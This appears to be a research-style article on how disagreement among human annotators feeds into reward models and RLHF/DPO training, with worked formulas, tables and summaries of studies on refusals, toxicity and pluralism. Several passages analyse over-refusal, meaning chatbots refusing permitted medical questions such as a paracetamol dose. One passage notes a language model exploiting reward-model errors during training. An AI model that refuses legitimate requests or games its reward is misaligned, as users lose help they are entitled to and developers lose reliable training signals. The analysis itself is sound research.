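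Because annotators' backgrounds only weakly predict their individual judgements, one annotator can't represent a group. If nine White men rate a conversation, the margin of error for the share of all White men who would call it unsafe is about 33 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 400 people. Few developers could afford that for every request, but they could estimate group differences across many requests, or pay for large panels on a few contested ones.

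A model's predictions based on an annotator's age and gender are also a poor substitute for that person's labels. People's own ratings are much more informative. In PluriHarms, GPT-4.1's predictions of individuals' ratings were off by an average of 25 points out of 100 when it was given 100 examples of the group's average ratings, and by 20 points when it was given the person's own ratings of the same requests.

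A developer may not need to tailor the model to each person, though. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had returning participants compare four models blind. Participants preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings to one that had only a description of them in its prompt. Adding a summary of their preferences to a demographic description made little difference. A model trained to adapt to each person's ratings did only marginally better than the pooled one. The researchers did not test a model trained on the ratings of a less varied group, so the result doesn't show how much the variety of participants helped.

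Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' traits predicted almost none of their inconsistency, so background is not a good guide to careful work either. When recruiting annotators, a developer could ask about experience relevant to the requests as well as age, gender and ethnicity. For the paracetamol question, it might ask whether they have worked in a pharmacy or cared for someone after an overdose.

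## What a reward model learns from a split vote

Suppose the five annotators split three to two in favour of the refusal on the paracetamol question, and make the same choices when retested. The disagreement is stable, so the developer has to decide what to train on. A majority vote records one win for the refusal, while a perspectivist would keep all five labels. The reward model learns different scores from the two options, but the resulting chatbots can be almost the same.

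Under the majority label, the training penalty for this pair keeps falling as the refusal's lead in score grows, from 0.51 at a lead of 0.41 to 0.02 at a lead of 4. The penalty never reaches zero, so the lead stops growing only if other pairs in the data limit it or training ends.

Keeping all five labels works like the soft label for the car-park comment. If p is the reward model's probability that an annotator prefers the refusal, the penalty is

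−0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is 0.6. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the refusal a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A larger lead now makes the penalty worse, raising it from 0.67 to 0.93 at a lead of 2.

Keeping the labels therefore makes the reward model's scores less extreme. But the refusal still scores higher, and the next stage of training amplifies even a small difference.

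### From a small lead to near-certain refusal

How much RLHF exaggerates the lead depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For two responses, the best solution is

odds of refusing = odds in the starting model × exp(lead / β)

If the starting model is equally likely to refuse or answer and β is 0.1, the odds of refusal become exp(0.405 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1. The trained model refuses 98.3% of the time, although two in five annotators wanted an answer. DPO has the same optimal solution.

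Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would refuse, again assuming it was equally likely to refuse or comply before this training.

| Annotators who prefer the refusal | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
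|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only the first column keeps the annotators' split. At the usual settings, a developer can keep every dissenting label in the data and still train a chatbot that almost never responds the way the dissenting annotators preferred.

The formula assumes that the reward model has learned the 60/40 split exactly, that only two responses are possible and that training runs to its optimum. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model answers 99 times in 100, the same training raises refusals only to about 37%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the penalty for drift passes on the starting model's biases. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the minority's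 view practically disappears, and they show that this can happen even with a perfect reward model. Stopping training early reduces the effect, but training still moves the model toward the wrong proportions.

Both groups propose a remedy that rewards variety in the model's responses. Slocum and colleagues split the drift penalty in two, giving variety its own weight, α. If the model starts out equally likely to refuse or not, the odds of refusal become 1.5 to the power 1/α. Setting α to 1 restores the 60/40 split, and setting it to 0.2 produces refusals 88% of the time. In their experiments, intermediate values worked best because text quality began to fall at high ones. They suggest that some exaggeration of the majority is useful when part of the disagreement is random error, which is another reason to retest annotators first. Xiao and colleagues' version brought two small models 29% and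 41% closer to the reward model's preferences.

For refusals, success would bring back the objection to distributional pluralism, that chance would decide whether a user gets an answer.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

The five labels also leave out how much each person cares. Suppose that, compared with getting an answer, a refusal is worth +1 to 60% of people, who find it slightly more prudent. To the other 40%, who have a feverish relative and no open pharmacy, it is worth −3. The average is

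0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6

Refusing wins the vote but leaves people worse off on average. If a refusal made the minority worse off by 1 instead of 3, the votes would be identical but the average effect would be +0.2. Nobody could distinguish these two populations by their votes alone, even with a million annotators.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instruction they followed and what mood they were in. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less,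 which saves most users a little time but means poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

They also prove a general version of the point about the two populations. If each person always chooses the response they prefer and the labels don't show who chose what, no method is guaranteed to rank responses by their average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons.

A developer could ask annotators how strongly they feel, but people use scales differently and could exaggerate to get their way. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, someone may feel very strongly that a chatbot should explain how to build a bomb.

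### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on the preferences of a divided population ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed list of responses, pairs drawn from that list uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

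With two responses, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but a third response can change the result. Suppose annotators also see response C, which gives the maximum dose with no warning. The cautious 60% rank the refusal (A) first, the careful answer (B) second and C last. The other 40% rank B first, C second and A last.

| Response | Share who prefer it to the first alternative | Share who prefer it to the second | Borda count |
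|---|---|---|---|
| A, refusal | 60% (over B) | 60% (over C) | 0.60 |
| B, careful answer | 40% (over A) | 100% (over C) | 0.70 |
| C, bare number | 40% (over A) | 0% (over B) | 0.20 |

The careful answer (B) now gets the highest score, although 60% of people still prefer the refusal (A) to it. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these three comparisons puts B's score about 0.31 above A's. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either response, training produces odds of about 21 to 1 in favour of B. With only A and B in the data, the odds were 57 to 1 in favour of A. The people and their views are the same in both cases, so the choice of responses to compare decides whether the chatbot refuses.

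Annotators who understood this could exploit it. If the cautious 60% pretended to prefer the bare number to the careful answer, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and the refusal would win. Borda count is well known in voting theory for rewarding this kind of dishonesty. Crowdworkers who see one pair at a time are unlikely to coordinate, but a group that wanted to influence a public feedback system might.

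The Borda order sometimes matches the order of average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary carelessness might meet these conditions, but a dispute over refusing does not, because the minority objects specifically to refusals.

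### How much benefit a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much benefit people can lose through such mistakes. They define an alignment method's distortion as the best average benefit any model could achieve divided by the average benefit the method's model achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people may get a third of the average benefit that was possible.

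They assume that each person's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose with some randomness. A person who gets benefit u(A) from one response and u(B) from the other chooses A with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−k × (u(A) − u(B)))]

where k measures how decisive people are. Siththaranjan and colleagues' model has no such randomness. The difference matters because strong feelings now partly show in the votes. People who hardly care choose almost at random, while people who care a lot are consistent.

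The earlier example fits this scale if the 60% get 1/3 from a refusal and 0 from an answer, while the 40% get 0 from a refusal and 1 from an answer. The average benefit is then 0.2 for refusing and 0.4 for answering. If k is 3, the majority, whose preference is mild, choose the refusal 73% of the time, and the minority, whose preference is strong, choose the answer 95% of the time. The refusal gets only 46% of the votes, so the answer wins, which is the better result. Raising k to 6 makes people's choices more consistent but the outcome worse, because the refusal then gets 53% of the votes, and a model that always refuses provides half the average benefit of one that always answers.

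Gölz and colleagues' main results assume an unlimited number of comparisons and consider one prompt at a time:

- If each person provides one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. For k = 6 the exact limit is 3.01.
- If the model may drift freely from its starting point, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of that limit (about 9 for k = 6), and for large k it is at least about k.
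- If the developer limits the drift, as developers do in practice, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k. For some ways of choosing which responses to compare, it has no upper bound at all.

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to both, reaches the lower limit of about k/2 in every setting analyzed. It looks for a model whose responses win, on average, at least half their comparisons with those of any other model within the same drift limit, and it does this without scoring responses. It doesn't preserve disagreement, however, because with two possible responses, no limit on drift and a 60/40 vote for refusal, the resulting model always refuses.

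The exponential result depends on an unusual situation in which annotators almost always compare each of two responses with a third, which the starting model hardly ever writes, instead of with each other. The scores then reflect how each response does against the third, but the trained model has to choose between the first two. Developers usually take the responses for comparison from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. Their bounds also describe worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit a typical chatbot loses.

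### What annotators disagree about in practice

These theorems would matter little if split votes were rare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, counted them in two collections of preference data, made up mainly of requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four annotators marked each pair as a tie or as a slight or significant preference for one response. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with the most disagreement, so the researchers obtained the individual labels from the dataset's creators.

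The researchers called a pair of responses "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one annotator had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and drew up a list of ten causes, more than one of which can apply to the same pair. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each collection to check that they applied the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate to good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 and 0.62).

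| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

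Most of the disagreement is about style. If the sample is representative, MultiPref contains only about 200 disputed pairs in which one response complies and the other refuses. In one, a user asked which concepts to put in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused, and the other called the question fascinating and discussed it. Disputes between two refusals were four times as common. In one, a user asked why Latinos are privileged, and the two responses corrected the assumption in different ways. A guideline that only covers when to refuse would not settle these disputes.

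Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect differing tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that disagreement is common, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues would point out that an annotator may choose between two responses of different lengths for no particular reason.

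How often annotators disagree also depends on what they are asked to judge. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators made opposing choices on 46% of MultiPref pairs when judging overall quality, but agreed fully on 87% when judging harmlessness. Many of the pairs they agreed on probably involve ordinary requests with nothing harmful in either response, so the 87% figure is a poor measure of agreement on contested refusals.

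### Why a small lead does not reveal a dispute

A reward model trained on every label should give similar scores to the two responses in a divided pair, so a developer could try to find disputes by looking for small score gaps. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models based on Llama 3 8B and 500 unseen pairs from each collection. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair, which is 0.5 for guessing.

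Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Those trained on every label scored 0.44 and 0.49. The gap between the rewards for the two responses was, if anything, slightly larger on divisive pairs than on the others.

Training on every label did make the models less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the average probability they gave to their favoured response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. It also fell from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. When a model only slightly favours one response, people may be divided, or they may find the two equally good. A single score cannot distinguish these cases, and only the first requires deciding whose view should prevail.

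### Giving each response a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' version, it predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is large if people would score the response very differently. The predicted share of people who prefer A to B is

Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Training fits the means and standard deviations to the recorded choices, just as it fits the scores of an ordinary reward model.

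Choices alone don't determine both the mean and the standard deviation. A 60/40 split fits a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 as well as it fits a difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. In their experiments without extra information, the two numbers also remained closely correlated, so the spread revealed little beyond the mean.

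Zhang and colleagues' version also uses ties and the strength of each preference. It treats a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the model to the share of annotators who gave each label. The table shows the labels the model would predict for two pairs that both have an average difference of zero, depending on the spread of the difference.

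| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a lead of zero, even though people are indifferent about the first and divided over the second. For HelpSteer2, which has scores for individual responses, the researchers also trained a model to predict what share of annotators would give each score from 1 to 5. This model treats a response as divisive if it is likely to get both ones and fives.

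| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Annotators' choices predicted, MultiPref | Annotators' choices predicted, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, every label | 0.44 | 0.49 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and spread, trained on choices only | 0.55 | 0.57 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and spread, trained on ties and strength too | 0.62 | 0.58 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Share of annotators giving each score | – | 0.65 | – | 65.9% |

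The better distributional models detected disputes without becoming noticeably worse at predicting choices. But an AUROC of 0.65 means that the model ranks the wrong pair as more divisive about a third of the time. That is accurate enough to choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but not to replace the annotators.

### What a developer could do with the spread

The simplest use of the spread is to set divisive pairs aside. A developer could collect more labels for them, write a rule that covers them or leave them out of training. Wang and colleagues show that a developer can also use the spread to judge when not to trust the reward model. When they dropped the 30% of harmlessness comparisons about which their model was least certain, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.5%.

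A developer could also penalise the spread directly by training on a low percentile of the scores instead of the mean. Suppose a refusal has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while an answer has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The answer scores higher on average. But at the first percentile, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, the refusal scores about −0.2 and the answer about −3.2, so training would favour the refusal.

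Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, without labeling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25% of the jailbreak prompts. One distributional model did so on 32% when they compared responses by the mean of its predicted scores, and on 13% when they used the first percentile. The distributional model predicted choices about helpfulness slightly less accurately than the ordinary model (66% compared with 68%).

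The researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores or test for over-refusal, which is the obvious risk. If some annotators consider any mention of a dose dangerous, scores for the careful answer to the paracetamol question will vary widely, and the penalty for disagreement will favour a refusal that everyone finds mediocre. The method would give a few worried annotators something close to a veto. The penalty could also favour the answer if annotators disagreed more about the refusal.

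Zhang and colleagues suggest another use, finding divisive prompts in the tests that compare chatbots. Many of these tests use a language model as the judge. On MultiPref, a model judge picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of those on which they diverged.

The judge also showed consistent preferences. When people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, it chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and rated the rest as ties. When the dispute was between two refusals, it preferred the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time, and the one that criticised the user 65% of the time. The OpenAI policy that Mu and colleagues describe treats criticism as a fault in a refusal, so a chatbot that followed that policy perfectly could score lower with this judge.

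The judge wasn't necessarily wrong, since people disagreed about these pairs too. But a company whose model refuses whenever a substantial minority sees a danger would look worse in such a test than one whose model complies. If the company also used the judge as an annotator, its training data would clearly favor complying where people had split.

### Training a language model on these scores

Fang and colleagues used such a reward model to train a small language model. To fix the scale of the means and standard deviations, they added two coarse labels for each response, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. An existing reward model or a language model acting as judge supplied these labels. With thresholds of −1 and 1, a response that 84% of people would put above the first and 16% above the second has a mean of 0 and a standard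 deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

The researchers trained several reward models on MultiPref, used each to train Llama 3.2 1B with RLHF, and scored its responses to 500 new prompts with a larger reward model. The language model's scores soon fell when the reward model was trained on majority labels or was distributional but had no threshold labels, because the language model learned to exploit errors in the reward. When the distributional reward model had threshold labels, training remained stable and the scores were high. But those labels also gave it information about quality that the other reward models lacked, so the improvement may not come from modelling disagreement.

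Wang and colleagues instead used a reward model that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this 32 times for one response gives 32 scores, which can form separate clusters if people's opinions do. The scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that received both high and low helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of those that people roughly agreed on. The model therefore picks up real disagreement, but often predicts disagreement where people roughly agree.

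Wang and colleagues then used this reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, which did slightly better than models trained with two ordinary reward models. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 and 71.5, and 2.0 on the harder Arena-Hard test, compared with 1.3 and 1.0. They average the sampled scores into one number for use in standard RLHF, so the spread no longer affects which response scores higher. If the average favours refusing by 0.41, training with β at 0.1 still leads to odds of 57 to 1 in favour of refusing.

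*SHALA-LLM* (2026) applies the idea to the language model's own training. It rewards outputs according to how closely they match the distribution of annotators' labels, and gives more weight to items that annotators disagree about more. Matching the distribution avoids reducing the labels to one number, but the weighting also emphasizes items that annotators disagreed about only because they misread them.

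Fang et al. and Wang et al. both measured general quality, but neither team reported how often its trained models refused or whether annotators in the minority liked the responses any better. To find out how a distributional reward would affect responses to the paracetamol question, a developer would have to train a model with it and count the refusals.

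## Models trained on the same ratings, sorted and combined in different ways

To find out whether keeping raters' disagreement makes a chatbot safer, a developer has to train at least two models on the same ratings, combined differently for each. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with seven language models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They also varied whose ratings the models learned from and how fine the rating scale was.

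The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five prompts about gender, each with one response, and gave every response five separate ratings for how far they agreed that it was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive or helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings, a fifth of them about toxicity. A model without safety filtering wrote the responses, and was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

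The 1,761 responses had an average of 3.1 raters each, and for 85% of them the raters did not all choose the same point on the five-point scale. That figure counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement, so raters differed less often about whether a response was toxic at all.

The researchers then used DPO to train the seven models, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. DPO learns from pairs of responses, so they treated the better-rated response as chosen and the worse-rated one as rejected. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' toxicity from 0 to 1.

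### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues report that men had 18% lower odds than women of agreeing that a response was toxic. If a woman had a 50% chance of agreeing, a comparable man would have a 45% chance. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of calling a response emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

The researchers trained separate models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison.

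| Ratings compared | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals' and conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings |

In each case, the stricter group's ratings produced the better score. DPO learns only which of two responses is better, so raters can't teach a model higher standards just by rating every response more harshly. If every woman rated every response exactly one point more toxic than every man did, both groups would put the responses in the same order, and DPO would learn the same thing from each. The 0.035 difference must therefore come from something else, such as women and men ranking responses differently, or from chance.

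The reported p-value of 0.002 shows that the difference was consistent across seven models, but all seven learned from the same women and the same men, so the difference could still be due to chance in which raters were chosen. Orlikowski and colleagues dealt with this problem by also assigning people to groups at random, and the same control would have helped here.

Better evidence that group-specific training picks up a group's own views comes from *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), which trained a separate DPO model for each of several social groups. On new questions, a group's own model chose the group's most common answer 40.6% of the time, compared with 28.0% for a model trained for another group. Every group's model improved, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened, even though each model was trained on the same amount of data. The paper measured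 agreement with each group's answers but did not assess whether those answers were safe.

### Five points, three points or two

To test rating scales, Ali and colleagues made two coarser copies of the toxicity ratings. One merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", leaving three points. The other also dropped the neutral ratings, leaving two. Training on the five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model, while the three-point ratings lowered it by 0.225 and the two-point ratings by 0.198. The reduction was about 22% larger with five points than with two.

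Nobody in this experiment answered on a two-point scale. Without a "neutral" option, annotators would have had to pick a side, and their choices might have been informative. The two-point copy also contained fewer ratings. It merged "disagree" with "strongly disagree", so DPO could no longer learn to prefer one response to another when their ratings differed only in that way. The result is a good reason to keep the detail annotators have already supplied, but it is weaker evidence about which scale to show them. The researchers acknowledge this when they recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly.

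### Five ways to combine three ratings

The main result concerns what to do when raters disagree. Suppose three people each rate two responses for toxicity, from 1 ("strongly disagree" that the response is toxic) to 5 ("strongly agree"). Response X gets 5, 2 and 2, and response Y gets 3, 3 and 1.

| Method | X | Y | Which response looks less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 | 3 | X |
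| Average, rounded | 3 | 2 | Y |
| One rater per response | 5 or 2 | 3 or 1 | Y in five of the nine possible draws |
| Full consensus | dropped | dropped | no comparison |
| All ratings | 5, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 1 | Y in five of the nine possible comparisons |

The strength of the first rater's objection to X doesn't affect the majority vote, but it reverses the result when the ratings are averaged. The last row is based on the assumption that the researchers compared every rating of X with every rating of Y. Ali and colleagues state in their supplement that each judgement became a training pair, but they don't explain how they matched the responses.

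The next table adds the number of toxicity labels each method leaves, calculated from the number of responses and the rate of disagreement.

| Method | Labels left | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater per response | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 / 0.158 = 1.53). The researchers conclude that disagreement between raters contains meaningful information and that inclusive methods improve safety.

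### Whether disagreement explains the 53%

Averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, which is about 85% of the advantage that keeping all the ratings had over majority voting. Like majority voting, averaging produces one number per response, so it doesn't preserve individual disagreement.

One likely reason is that an average reflects how strongly people objected. Another is that Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, and with so few raters there must have been many ties. If two people rate a response and disagree, the majority label is picked at random, and three people can easily choose three different points on the scale. Random tie-breaking probably explains why majority voting did hardly better than using one rater.

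Averaging also reduces error. If all raters had the same view of toxicity but made independent mistakes, the average of three ratings would have an error about 42% smaller than that of a single rating. Someone who regards disagreement as noise would therefore expect averaging to succeed. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) make a related objection to keeping every label, arguing that labelling data always contains noise and that only some disagreement is interesting.

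The result for one rater per response also casts some doubt on the researchers' conclusion. A person who disagrees with two others still supplies the label a third of the time, so this method keeps dissenting opinions in about the same proportion as the full set, but has only a third of the ratings. If dissent were what lowered toxicity, using one rater should have worked nearly as well as using all of them, but it did worse than majority voting. This suggests that the amount of data mattered, though it isn't conclusive, because only the full set contains several opinions of the same response.

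Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings when they compared social groups, but they do not report doing so when they compared ways of combining ratings. More training pairs usually mean more updates, which move a model further from its starting point. The effect should be largest for full consensus, which keeps only about 15% of responses. If both responses in a pair must have full consensus, and the chance of each having it is independent, only about 2% of pairs remain. The poor result for consensus may therefore be mostly due to having only 260 labels.

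A fairer comparison would repeat each majority label as many times as the response had raters. Both versions would then have 5,475 labels, so any remaining difference would come from the content of the labels. Until someone runs it, the most informative comparison is between averaging and majority voting, because both use one label for each of the same 1,761 responses.

### What a toxicity score leaves out

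A single model judged all the results. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 85% of them, a sample size that gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The judge's prompt defined toxicity much as the researchers had defined it for participants, so the experiment measures safety by one standard, and a model could score well without reflecting the views of anyone who disagreed with that standard.

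The score also depends on factors that have little to do with toxicity labels. When Ali and colleagues trained models only on ratings of emotional awareness, toxicity still fell by about 0.146, the same as when they used one rater's toxicity label for each response. A model that learns to write in a kinder tone evidently gets much of the benefit. The training method mattered more. With ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization, which compares several of the model's own responses and rewards the better ones, lowered it by only 0.020.

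The lower toxicity didn't come from a general loss of ability, since six of the seven models' scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than 3 percentage points under any of the five methods. But the researchers don't report how often the trained models refused. A bare refusal isn't toxic, so a model that declined every question about gender would get an excellent toxicity score. The toxicity test would also rate the refusal and the careful answer to the paracetamol question as equally good.

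### Whether permissive dissent makes a model less safe

Developers may worry that keeping the votes of people who want risky requests answered will make the model answer more of them. The toxicity experiment doesn't settle this, because a rater who calls every response harmless ranks none above another and so gives DPO no preference of their own to learn from. But when annotators choose between a refusal and an answer, a permissive annotator picks the answer, and that vote counts directly against the refusal.

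Ordinary DPO may suppress such votes even when they remain in the data. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) divided test examples by whether they reflected majority or minority preferences, then tracked the reward margin, which is how much more reward the model assigns to the chosen response than to the rejected one. During training, the margin grew on majority examples but was negative and kept falling on minority examples, where the model favoured the response the minority had rejected. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes a similar failure in a reward model trained on controlled data, but does not train a language model on those rewards.

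This is consistent with a split vote, where a small majority for refusing produces near-certain refusal. It also suggests that keeping permissive minority labels in ordinary DPO does limited damage to safety but also has limited benefit for the annotators who gave them, because the majority usually still decides the response. The exception would be requests where close to half of the annotators are permissive, since a few votes can then change which response wins.

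Methods that protect minorities on purpose carry more risk. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) proposes training a model to fit the group it currently serves worst. Because this can make the model worse on average, the paper includes a compromise:

loss = (1 − χ) × average loss + χ × loss for the worst-served group

A low loss means the model fits a group's choices well, and χ sets how much weight training gives to the group it fits worst. Suppose 80% of annotators are cautious and 20% are permissive. One model has a loss of 0.40 for the cautious group and 0.90 for the permissive one, an average of 0.50 when weighted by group size. A second has losses of 0.60 and 0.65, which average 0.61. With χ at 0, training favours the first model. Once χ is above about 0.31, training favours the second, which fits the permissive group much better and the cautious group worse.

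The formula protects whichever group the model fits worst, whatever that group wants. The change may reduce over-refusal if the group's members want careful medical answers, but it makes the model more dangerous if they want instructions for making weapons. A developer could use the method only on contested requests and apply a fixed rule to the rest.

Dissenters are often stricter than the majority, however. *Whose View of Safety?* includes a simulation with 637 raters and 1,000 AI-generated images. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then looked for images that the group would probably flag and the others would pass. Of the 450 images chosen to test for bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that other raters would have passed. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men would have passed.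 A majority vote dominated by other groups would have let these images through.

The researchers had picked images that divided trained safety raters, so such cases would be rarer in ordinary use. They left training an image model on the ratings to future work. Oesterling and colleagues found dissent in the same direction in some DICES conversations, which a majority within one group called unsafe and the overall majority called safe.

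Ghafouri and colleagues, on the other hand, found that less consistent annotators gave more permissive ratings, although people who notice differences in severity may score lower on their measure of consistency. If they are right, some permissive dissent is unreliable and a retest would remove it. Either way, a developer can't predict whether keeping dissent will make a model more or less cautious without checking whether the outvoted annotators were stricter or more permissive than the majority.

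### Giving dissenters something to choose

Keeping every label doesn't help if the responses don't differ on the point people disagree about. If both responses to the paracetamol question are refusals, an annotator who wants an answer can't express that preference.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows how common this problem is. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses written to reflect different values. For example, one response to a question about grief might appeal to faith, and another might say that healing takes time. People's preferences varied widely within every country. Yet the English responses of 21 language models covered only 41% of those preferences, because all the models leaned towards secular and individualist values. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model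 in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time.

A one-line instruction to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the change affects what models can learn. They took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose whichever response better fitted a given value, such as tradition. With fine-tuning methods including DPO, models trained on ordinary responses from 21 models beat the original model about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on the deliberately varied responses, which all came from one model, won between 70% and 90% of the time.

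The same GPT-4o judge chose the labels and graded the trained models, so this part of the work involved no human disagreement. It shows that a model can learn an unusual value from suitable pairs, but not what happens when people with opposing values label the same pairs. The researchers also didn't test whether the trained models became less safe. Ali and colleagues' data had some variety in values, since their instructions to the response model ranged from empathy to patriarchy.

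For *LIVS* (2025), researchers worked with Montréal residents for several years on criteria for inclusive public spaces, such as whether a place looks inviting or accessible. None of the criteria concerned harmful content. The researchers then used DPO to train the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on residents' choices, and people moderately preferred the trained model's images to the original model's.

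### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how often a chatbot refuses when only the method of combining votes on refusals changes. Muhumuza and colleagues found that averaging makes hate-speech classifiers overconfident on contested cases. They hypothesize that it does the same to reward models and recommend testing this directly.

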